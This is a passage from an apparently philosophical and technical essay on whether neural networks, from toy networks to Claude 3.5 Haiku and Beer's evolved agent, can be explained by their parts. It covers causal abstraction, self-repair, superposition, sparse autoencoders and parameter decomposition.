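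With the base (1, 2, 3), the new coordinates are 3, −1 and 3. The source (4, 5, 9) has a first coordinate of 9. Moving it into the base run gives 9, −1 and 3, which converts back to (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12. We would expect this output from a network that adds the first two numbers first, and the same holds for any other pair of inputs. With coordinates based on *y* + *z*, the network also passes perfectly as one that adds the last two first. In both cases, we did the intermediate addition when we changed coordinates.

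Researchers use maps like this because a variable may be spread over many units, in which case no single unit will match it. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation of the coordinates so that interchange interventions succeed as often as possible.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible change of coordinates, however complicated. They proved that almost any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, if we test only with states that real inputs can produce. The proof makes five assumptions:

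1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's variables in order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The argument relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves a distinct state, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the state, calculate whatever the algorithm needs, and put the result in the right coordinate. After the swap, the map can convert the coordinates back into a state that leads to the algorithm's answer.

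The result does not apply to the seesaw's twin because it violates the second assumption. The twin's first layer holds only the difference between the two turning forces, and no change of coordinates can recover either force from that difference. The network that adds the last two numbers first also violates this assumption if its state contains only *x* and *y* + *z*. Large language models may satisfy it, because Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly keep every input distinct, assuming exact arithmetic.

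Their experiments show that such maps can be found in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Anna and Ben met at the station. Ben gave a ticket to", where the next word should be "Anna". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a complicated map, IIA was near 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task, because the map itself had learned it.

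On a simpler task with yes-or-no answers, a complicated map reached over 80% on a small network with random weights. With a rotation, one algorithm had seemed to fit the network's early layers much better than its third, but with the complicated map it fitted all three almost perfectly.

### Restrictions on the map

A test can therefore support an algorithm only if something limits the map. Researchers have proposed several limits, and each assumes something about the network.

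| Restriction | What it assumes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable has its own units | Units are the natural carriers of information | It misses variables spread over many units |
| The map is linear | Networks encode variables along straight directions | Some features seem to be encoded in other ways |
| The map is as simple as possible | A true match is easy to read off | Nobody knows how much simplicity is worth how much accuracy |
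| The map works on new kinds of input | A true match doesn't depend on the training examples | Someone has to choose which inputs are different enough |
| The circuit is as small as possible | Networks contain one simplest mechanism | Several circuits may be equally small |
| Parts left out must have no effect | The algorithm covers everything the network does for the task | Few explanations of large networks could pass |

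Linear maps are the most common choice. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, IIA with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while IIA with the most complicated map was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear map was measuring something about the model. Sutter and colleagues find the result persuasive but admit they can't justify it formally, and they note that even with a linear map, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. Geiger and colleagues think that requiring linear maps is too restrictive, because it could rule out real structure in advance.

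Linearity isn't enough, because the misleading coordinates in the network that copies three numbers were linear. Accounting for the rest of that network's state helps, because the hidden layer still contains *x* − *y*, so the network hasn't yet combined the two numbers into one. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation should cover all of a network's states, or show that whatever it leaves out has no effect. They found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

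Testing on new inputs seems more promising, but ordinary new examples are too easy a test. The complicated maps for the yes-or-no task worked on examples outside their training data, even though the network had random weights. But when Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia maps on sentences with entirely new names, IIA was low.

It would be sensible to combine these restrictions with the control from the Othello experiments, which is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. It also helps to train the map only to read a variable, as in those experiments, and not to make the interventions succeed.

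### How a language model tracks the length of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, uses different kinds of evidence to support one account of how a large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives text as tokens, which don't show how wide a line is, so it has to compute the width from the lengths of the words.

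A person might count the characters on the current line, subtract that number from the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. If the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has 44, there is room for 6 more. The word "machine" needs 8, including the space before it, so it goes on the next line.

Gurnee and colleagues found internal states for each quantity in this calculation. The model represents the number of characters since the last line break as a position along a winding curve in a space of about six dimensions. Attention heads in the first layers build up this count from token lengths, with each head contributing part of it.

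The model represents the line width in a similar way. To compare the count with the width, some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the curves line up when the count is slightly below the width. Each of these heads responds most strongly at one distance from the end of the line. Together, several heads that peak at different distances give a good estimate of the space left.

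The last step determines whether the next word fits. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the likely next word along nearly perpendicular directions. If we plot one against the other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't, so later parts can do this with a weighted sum.

To test the account, Gurnee and colleagues took the small space that represents the character count and replaced the model's state there with the average state for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. They obtained the averages by grouping states by character count, without training a map to make the interventions succeed. The averages lie on a curve within a few fixed dimensions, so the map has much less freedom than those Sutter and colleagues used on random networks.

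Some inputs disrupt the counting. When the characters "@@" were inserted into a line, the model's prediction of the line break got worse. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to "@@" instead, perhaps because these characters act as a marker in records of changes to computer code. The account of the heads places the mistake in the counting step, before the model compares the count with the line width. An explanation that only matched the model's correct answers would give no reason to expect this mistake.

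This explanation's components are groups of attention heads and directions in the hidden state, and no step belongs to a single layer. The study also covers only one model. Hu and colleagues recommend checking which features of a mechanism remain the same across networks, and cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable while the components carrying it out changed. Another model might count characters and compare the total with the line width without using the same curve or arrangement of heads.

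## When the parts have no separate roles, and what to use instead

The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines gives each group of attention heads its own job. Clark expected this approach to work badly for some systems, and in *Being There* he describes three things that can get in its way:

- The causes of a behaviour may lie partly outside the system. If a traveller finds the way by following signposts, the route isn't stored anywhere in the traveller's brain.
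- The parts may be so alike that their organisation does all the explaining.
- The parts may differ, but what each one does may depend on what the others are doing, and change from moment to moment.

Clark says that explanation by parts works best for "aggregate systems", a term he takes from the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt. In Clark's usage, the parts of an aggregate system behave in the relevant way even in isolation, and a small number of subsystems can explain the interesting behaviour of the whole. For example, a washing machine's pump can still move water after it is removed from the machine, and the unit *L* in the seesaw network gives 2*a* + *b* whatever *R* does.

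Wimsatt's own notion, in *Forms of Aggregativity* (1986), is much stricter. A property of a whole is aggregative only if, among other things, it survives swapping the parts around and doesn't depend on the parts helping or hindering one another. The mass of a heap of sand is aggregative, but a washing machine's ability to wash clothes isn't, because it wouldn't survive swapping the pump and the heater. Clark's aggregate systems therefore have an organisation in which each part keeps its role. Clark treats this as a matter of degree, since more of the explanation has to come from the organisation as the interactions become more complex.

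| Obstacle | What an investigator would see |
|---|---|
| Causes lie partly in the surroundings | The network's response to a fixed input doesn't predict how it behaves in the task |
| Parts are too alike | Removing or reordering parts does little, and a description of one fits its neighbours |
| Roles depend on other parts | The effect of removing a part changes with what else is present, or with the moment of removal |
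| One part has many unrelated roles | The part responds to things with nothing in common, and removing it slightly damages many tasks |

The last row isn't on Clark's list, but researchers who study large networks run into it constantly.

### Layers that refine the same estimate

Van Gelder (1991), in *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation*, saw little use in explaining distributed networks by their parts. He argued that the "parts" are too many and too similar, and that some of the most important quantities, such as a network's energy, don't describe a part at all. He points out that an engine's revolutions per minute, unlike its carburettor, aren't something a mechanic can take out.

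A tiny network shows what he means by energy. Three units each hold 1 or −1, and every unit is connected to the other two. The units take turns to adopt the sign of the other two units' sum, or stay as they are if the sum is zero. The energy is

*E* = −(*s*₁*s*₂ + *s*₁*s*₃ + *s*₂*s*₃).

From the state (1, 1, −1), where the energy is 1, the third unit changes sign. The network reaches (1, 1, 1), where the energy is −3, and stops. It always ends on the majority value by moving to lower energy. All three units follow the same rule, so there is no point in listing their roles separately. Energy is a collective variable, a quantity that tracks a pattern in the interaction of many parts and belongs to no single part. Bechtel and Richardson make a similar point in *Discovering Complexity*, where they treat networks as systems whose organisation explains more than the units' separate contributions.

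Klaus Greff, Rupesh Srivastava and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a milder form of sameness in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2017). In their account, the blocks within a stage (a run of blocks whose hidden states have the same size) all estimate the same features, and each block improves on the estimate before it. This would explain why deleting or shuffling layers in a residual network usually isn't disastrous, as it should be if each layer built new features out of the previous layer's.

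If every block's estimate is right on average, its correction must average zero:

average of *f*ₖ = average of *x*ₖ − average of *x*ₖ₋₁ = 0

Here *x*ₖ is the state after block *k*, and *f*ₖ is what that block adds. Suppose the right value of some feature is 10 for two images. The estimates might be 6 and 14 after one block, 8 and 12 after the next, and 9 and 11 after the third. The corrections for the two images cancel out, while the errors shrink. In a 50-layer image classifier, Greff and colleagues compared each block's state with the state at the end of its stage. The differences averaged close to zero throughout, and their spread fell as the stage went on.

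This is weaker evidence than it looks. The difference between a state and the final one is the sum of everything the remaining blocks add, and that sum would usually shrink towards the end even if the blocks' additions were unrelated. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2018), checking whether each block moves the state in a direction that reduces the classifier's error. They concluded that the early blocks mostly build new features and the later ones mostly refine them, which is still a division of labour, but a coarser one than a separate role for every layer.

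Language models may be similar. Csordás, Manning and Potts, whose layer-skipping experiments found that late layers mainly adjust the current prediction, also fitted linear maps from the states of a shallower model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The researchers take this to mean that the deeper model spreads the same work over more layers rather than adding new steps.

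In some recent models, the sameness is by design. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues describe a language model that runs the same block of four layers as many times as the user chooses. Every pass uses the same weights, so we can't learn from the weights how the passes' roles differ. The researchers instead followed the hidden state from pass to pass. For many tokens it settled at a fixed point, and for some, including numbers in mathematics problems, it moved in an orbit. The four layers inside the block may still have different roles. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Wenquan Lu and colleagues report that how well they could read this model's hidden states depended heavily on which layer they examined.

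### Parts that make up for one another

Ablation is the usual way to find a part's causal role, but later parts may respond to the ablation. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy the right name into the answer, but removing all of these heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little took over.

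Thomas McGrath and colleagues found self-repair between whole layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They studied factual recall in a language model with seven billion parameters. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The model had trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts at random during training, so dropout could not have taught it to cope with missing parts.

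In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the right token's score without going through later parts. If a head has a direct effect of 2 and removing it lowers the score by only 1.4, later parts have repaired 0.6, or 30%. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied a great deal between texts, sometimes raising the score above its original value.

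Some of this repair comes from rescaling alone. Before a transformer calculates its output scores, it divides the final state by a measure of the state's size. Suppose the state is 6 in the direction of the right answer and 8 in a perpendicular direction, so its length is 10 and the scaled score is 0.6. Removing a head that contributed 2 in the answer direction leaves 4 and 8, with a length of about 8.9. Dividing by the old length would give 0.40, but dividing by the new one gives 0.45. Rescaling has recovered about a quarter of the loss, although no later part has replaced the head's function. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling can repair up to 30% of a head's direct effect. They traced other repair to small sets of feed-forward units that normally lower the answer's score and do so less when the head is missing.

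Joakim Edin and colleagues identified another arithmetical source of compensation in *GIM* (2025). An attention head's proportions always add up to one, so cutting off one position increases the others' shares. If two positions hold the same information and each has a share of 0.45, cutting off either one raises the other's share to about 0.82. The head loses less than a tenth of the information, though it would lose all of it if both were cut off. The usual tests therefore underestimate every part that helped to set the original proportions.

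Another cause of self-repair suggests a better way to describe such parts. *Copy Suppression* (Callum McDougall and colleagues, 2023) explains one head in GPT-2 that lowers the score of a word when earlier parts of the network predict it and it has already appeared in the text. If the experimenter removes the parts that made the prediction, this head has nothing to lower. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the name-completion task to this mechanism. The head does the same job before and after those parts are removed, and the job is easy to state as long as the statement mentions them.

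Self-repair is therefore a bigger problem for ablation experiments than for componential explanation. The name-completion circuit fails Clark's requirement that parts behave in the relevant way in isolation, but it meets the other requirement because a few groups of heads explain most of the behaviour.

### Parts that do many unrelated jobs

A single unit in a language model may respond to legal citations, Korean text and the names of fish. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic offered an explanation, which they called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). If only a few features are present at a time, a network can store more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others.

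For example, two units can store three features if the features' directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit like those in the seesaw network can detect a feature by using that feature's direction as its weights. When only the first feature is present, the state is (1, 0) and the three later units' totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the features are recovered exactly. When the first two features are present together, the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the later units still detect the right features, but at half strength. This works well as long as features rarely occur together.

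Removing the first of the two units erases the first feature and weakens the other two by a quarter. An investigator who treats units as the components will therefore find one that contributes to all three features. The features themselves are distinct, so the failure to find separate roles comes from choosing units as the parts.

Large models seem to rely heavily on superposition. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that the openly available language models they examined represent far more features than they have dimensions, and that the resulting interference helps explain why wider models make fewer errors.

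Arithmetic is difficult to explain for a different reason. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues report that language models solve problems such as 226 − 68 with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. A small fraction of the feed-forward units accounted for most of the models' performance on these problems. Each of these units responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and raised the scores of the answers that fit it.

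Suppose one unit makes every answer from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three, and it is the correct answer. The order in which the units act doesn't matter. Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by removing units whose heuristics applied to a particular sum, which damaged the answer more than removing the same number of other important units.

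We can state each heuristic unit's role in a sentence, but there are too many units to meet Clark's requirement that a *small number* of subsystems be enough. The complete explanation is a long list, and knowing half of it gives only a rough idea of which sums the model will get wrong.

Later studies suggest that the list has some order to it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark report that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a method like the clock that Nanda and colleagues found in a much smaller network. This can be consistent with the heuristics, because a unit that responds to a wave with a period of ten and discards everything below a high threshold will look like a detector for numbers with one particular last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues,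 2025) describes two parallel routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the rough size of the answer, while the other computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. This is a short componential explanation whose parts are groups of learned features rather than individual units.

### An agent that catches circles

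In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer analyses a network that affects its own input as it runs, which none of the networks above does during a single pass. The network controls a simulated agent that slides left and right along a line while an object falls towards it. The agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven sensors each measure the distance to the object along a different line of sight, five interneurons receive the sensor signals and one another's outputs, and two motor neurons move the agent.

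Unlike the units in the seesaw network, these neurons take time to respond. The state *s* of each neuron follows an equation of the form

*τ* d*s*/d*t* = −*s* + (weighted outputs of other neurons) + (sensor signal, if any)

so it drifts towards the total of its inputs, and the time constant *τ* determines how slowly. Simulated evolution set the weights, time constants and other numbers, selecting only for how far the agent was from the object at the end. The best agent scored 97% on 10,000 random trials.

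The agent moves under the object and then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the scans get smaller until the agent stops, but if it is a diamond, the agent pauses during one of the scans and then moves away. The object's width matters most. A circle is 30 units wide and a diamond about 42, and the agent begins to treat objects as diamonds at a width of about 33. Yet Beer found no evidence that any combination of interneurons represents width.

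The agent's neurons also don't store a decision that the motors then carry out. When Beer held an object still at a distance of 75, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond. At a distance of 50, it did the opposite. It never meets that situation in a normal trial, because it has already caught the circle or moved away from the diamond. When he swapped a circle for a diamond during the fall, the outcome switched back and forth several times depending on when he made the swap. You can't tell which objects the agent catches from the network's settled response to a fixed input.

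Beer first mapped every position the object could have relative to the agent, calculating the speed at which the agent would eventually move if the object stayed there. In some regions of the map the agent would move towards the object, in others away from it, and in a region near the centre it would stay still. The agent never quite reaches these speeds, because its neurons lag behind the changing input. The lag makes it overshoot, which produces the scanning. A typical circle crosses the agent's midline several times and enters the central region at the fourth crossing, where the agent comes to rest beneath it. With a wider object, the regions are larger and reach higher, so an avoidance region pushes the agent away before the fourth crossing.

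This explains why the agent also catches some objects almost as wide as a diamond. At those widths, the central region reaches high enough to trap them at the third crossing. If that is right, the agent should catch even wider diamonds at the second crossing, and still wider ones at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both effects, with a short run of catches between widths of about 48 and 54 and a gradual rise in catches from about 59. The agent had never met diamonds this wide during its evolution. A list of neurons and their jobs would give no reason to expect an agent that avoids diamonds to catch bigger ones.

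Beer also examined the neurons. Interneuron 9 drives the scans in one direction, and on the last scan before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active and shuts off interneuron 9. He predicted that the agent would miss its circles if he briefly cut the connection from 12 to 9 just as the object entered the central region, and the agent did miss them. This is an ordinary claim about parts, but it has to specify the timing, because the same interneurons are active several times during a trial, with different effects each time.

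The results come from one agent, the best that Beer evolved in a series of runs. Only half of those runs passed 90%. He notes that nobody had yet studied how far the analysis applies to other agents that solve the same task.

A language model that writes out its working has a similar but much slower loop with its surroundings. It takes the text it has written as input, so a digit it has to carry may be stored only in that text until the next pass.

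### Whether a dynamical explanation still describes parts

Beer's analysis is a dynamical explanation, the kind Wheeler wanted for networks that control a complete agent. Wheeler also argued that we can treat a network as computing over representations only when somebody has deliberately restricted its dynamics.

In the networks that most connectionists study, Wheeler says, the input sets a starting state, and the activity then moves to a resting state that the designer reads as the answer. In such networks it is natural to call both states representations. The activity settles so neatly because signals flow in only one direction or the connections are symmetrical, and because the units are all of one type and free of noise. Biological networks have none of these restrictions, and without them, in constantly changing surroundings, a network may never come to rest. Wheeler cites networks evolved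 by Brian Yamauchi and Beer that produced the right sequences of outputs mostly while still moving toward resting states they didn't reach. In his view, a state represents something only if other parts can detect and use it, so a resting state that the network never reaches can't be a representation.

Wheeler doesn't think it is enough for later parts to respond to the moving state instead. If the later and earlier parts constantly affect each other, it is no longer useful to describe them as sending each other messages.

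His argument has little force against explaining the zip code network, or a single pass through a transformer, by their parts, because signals in both flow only from input to output. It applies much better to Beer's agent, where catching a circle depends on whether the neurons have time to settle before the object moves on.

Even there, dynamical explanation may be less of a rival to explanation by parts than it seems. Zednik (2011) argues in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* that Beer describes a mechanism with two working parts, the embodied brain and the environment. The map shows how the environment affects the brain, by giving the speed that each position of the object would eventually produce. The paths across the map show the brain's effect on the environment, since each movement changes what the sensors receive next. On this reading, Beer's equations are a language for describing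 the parts, as a diagram or plain English could be.

Beer describes the contribution of each of the two parts by asking what it would do if the other were held fixed. Zednik cites this in answer to the usual objection that parts which continuously affect each other can't have separate roles. Beer's description also supports predictions about interventions, such as that enlarging the central region should produce more catches. Supporting such predictions is a common test of whether someone has described a mechanism.

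Zednik seems right about Beer's explanation, but that explanation has only two parts, and one of them is the whole nervous system. Beer's results are mixed on whether the parts *inside* the network have separate roles. He calculated a map for each of four interneurons and found that the sum of the four maps roughly matched the map for the whole network, which is surprisingly close to Wimsatt's strict idea of an aggregate. But the maps show only where the agent would settle, and its successes and mistakes also depend on what happens before it settles.

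Joe Faith defends functional analysis even for systems that have no modules. Cummins's version already allows this, because the simpler capacities can belong to the whole system. We can say that Beer's agent centres the object, scans it and then stays or leaves, although no neuron does only one of these things. An analysis like this describes how the behaviour is organised, but we can't use it to work out which neuron to cut.

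Van Gelder accepts that explaining why a system obeys certain equations may require an explanation by parts, but he denies that the dynamical explanation depends on one. Clark thinks we will need both kinds of explanation for brains. He expects advanced brains to have specialised parts that interact in such complex ways that the parts alone explain little of what interests psychologists. Beer's two successful predictions illustrate the use of both kinds, since one came from the shape of the paths and the other from a connection between two neurons.

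### Choosing different parts

The other response to failure is to look for better parts. If features lie along directions shared by many units, as in the example with three features and two units, we can use those directions as the parts.

The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild another network's hidden states out of a few ingredients at a time. It turns a state *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of which are zero, and rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of learned directions. A typical training goal is to minimise

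‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ*f*ᵢ

where *x̂* is the rebuilt state and *λ* sets the penalty for using many features. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to 512 units in a one-layer language model and extracted more than 4,000 features. People who compared the two without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret than the units.

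Beer's condition, as Clark quotes it, was that the components should be *reliably* identifiable, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the hidden states, not as a list of what the model really uses.

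Xiangchen Song and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), they argue that careful design makes the features far more repeatable. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from separate runs, where 1 would mean identical directions. The earlier figure counts the features that match closely, while this one averages over all of them, so the two don't directly contradict each other. But neither gives reason to think that the method recovers one fixed set of parts.

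The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions found by a first, and reported that many features break down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, divided into features for things like scientists, Germany and fame. Such features can still be used in an explanation at a chosen level of detail, just as a pump can even though it has parts of its own, but the result counts against calling them basic.

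More worryingly, Thomas Heap and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) that standard automatic scores for how interpretable features are were similar for trained transformers and untrained ones with random weights. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore reflect patterns in the text. As with probes, we need interventions to show that the model uses the feature.

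Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found the two routes for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku by combining features with interventions. They say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Another limitation is that the method relies on a replacement model, which uses sparse features to imitate the original only approximately.

Features describe what passes through a network, but a componential explanation must also describe what transforms it. Dan Braun and colleagues therefore divide up the network's weights in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They look for components that are as simple as possible and add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

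With this method, we can tell the two seesaw networks apart, although their outputs never differ. The original's first layer divides into two simple pieces, one calculating *L* from the left-hand loads and the other calculating *R* from the right-hand loads. When one side is empty, its piece can be removed without changing the answer. In the twin, the second unit's weights are the first unit's with the signs reversed, so the whole layer is a single piece of the same simple kind. But the method needs examples in which one side is empty. If both sides always carried loads, every input would need both of the original's pieces, and many other pairs of matrices with the same sum would do equally well.

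Braun and colleagues recovered the intended components in several toy networks, but their method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey developed a more robust version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). It predicts which components the network needs for each input, shrinks the others by random amounts, and trains the components so that the output stays the same. They also tested it on toy networks with known answers. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended the method to GPT-2 in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) and found components of the weights associated with concepts such as golf and basketball. Nobody knows the correct components for a model of that size, so these need the same tests as any other candidates. Researchers have to check whether the components reappear when someone repeats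 the search, and whether removing the ones for golf affects how the model handles golf but not basketball.
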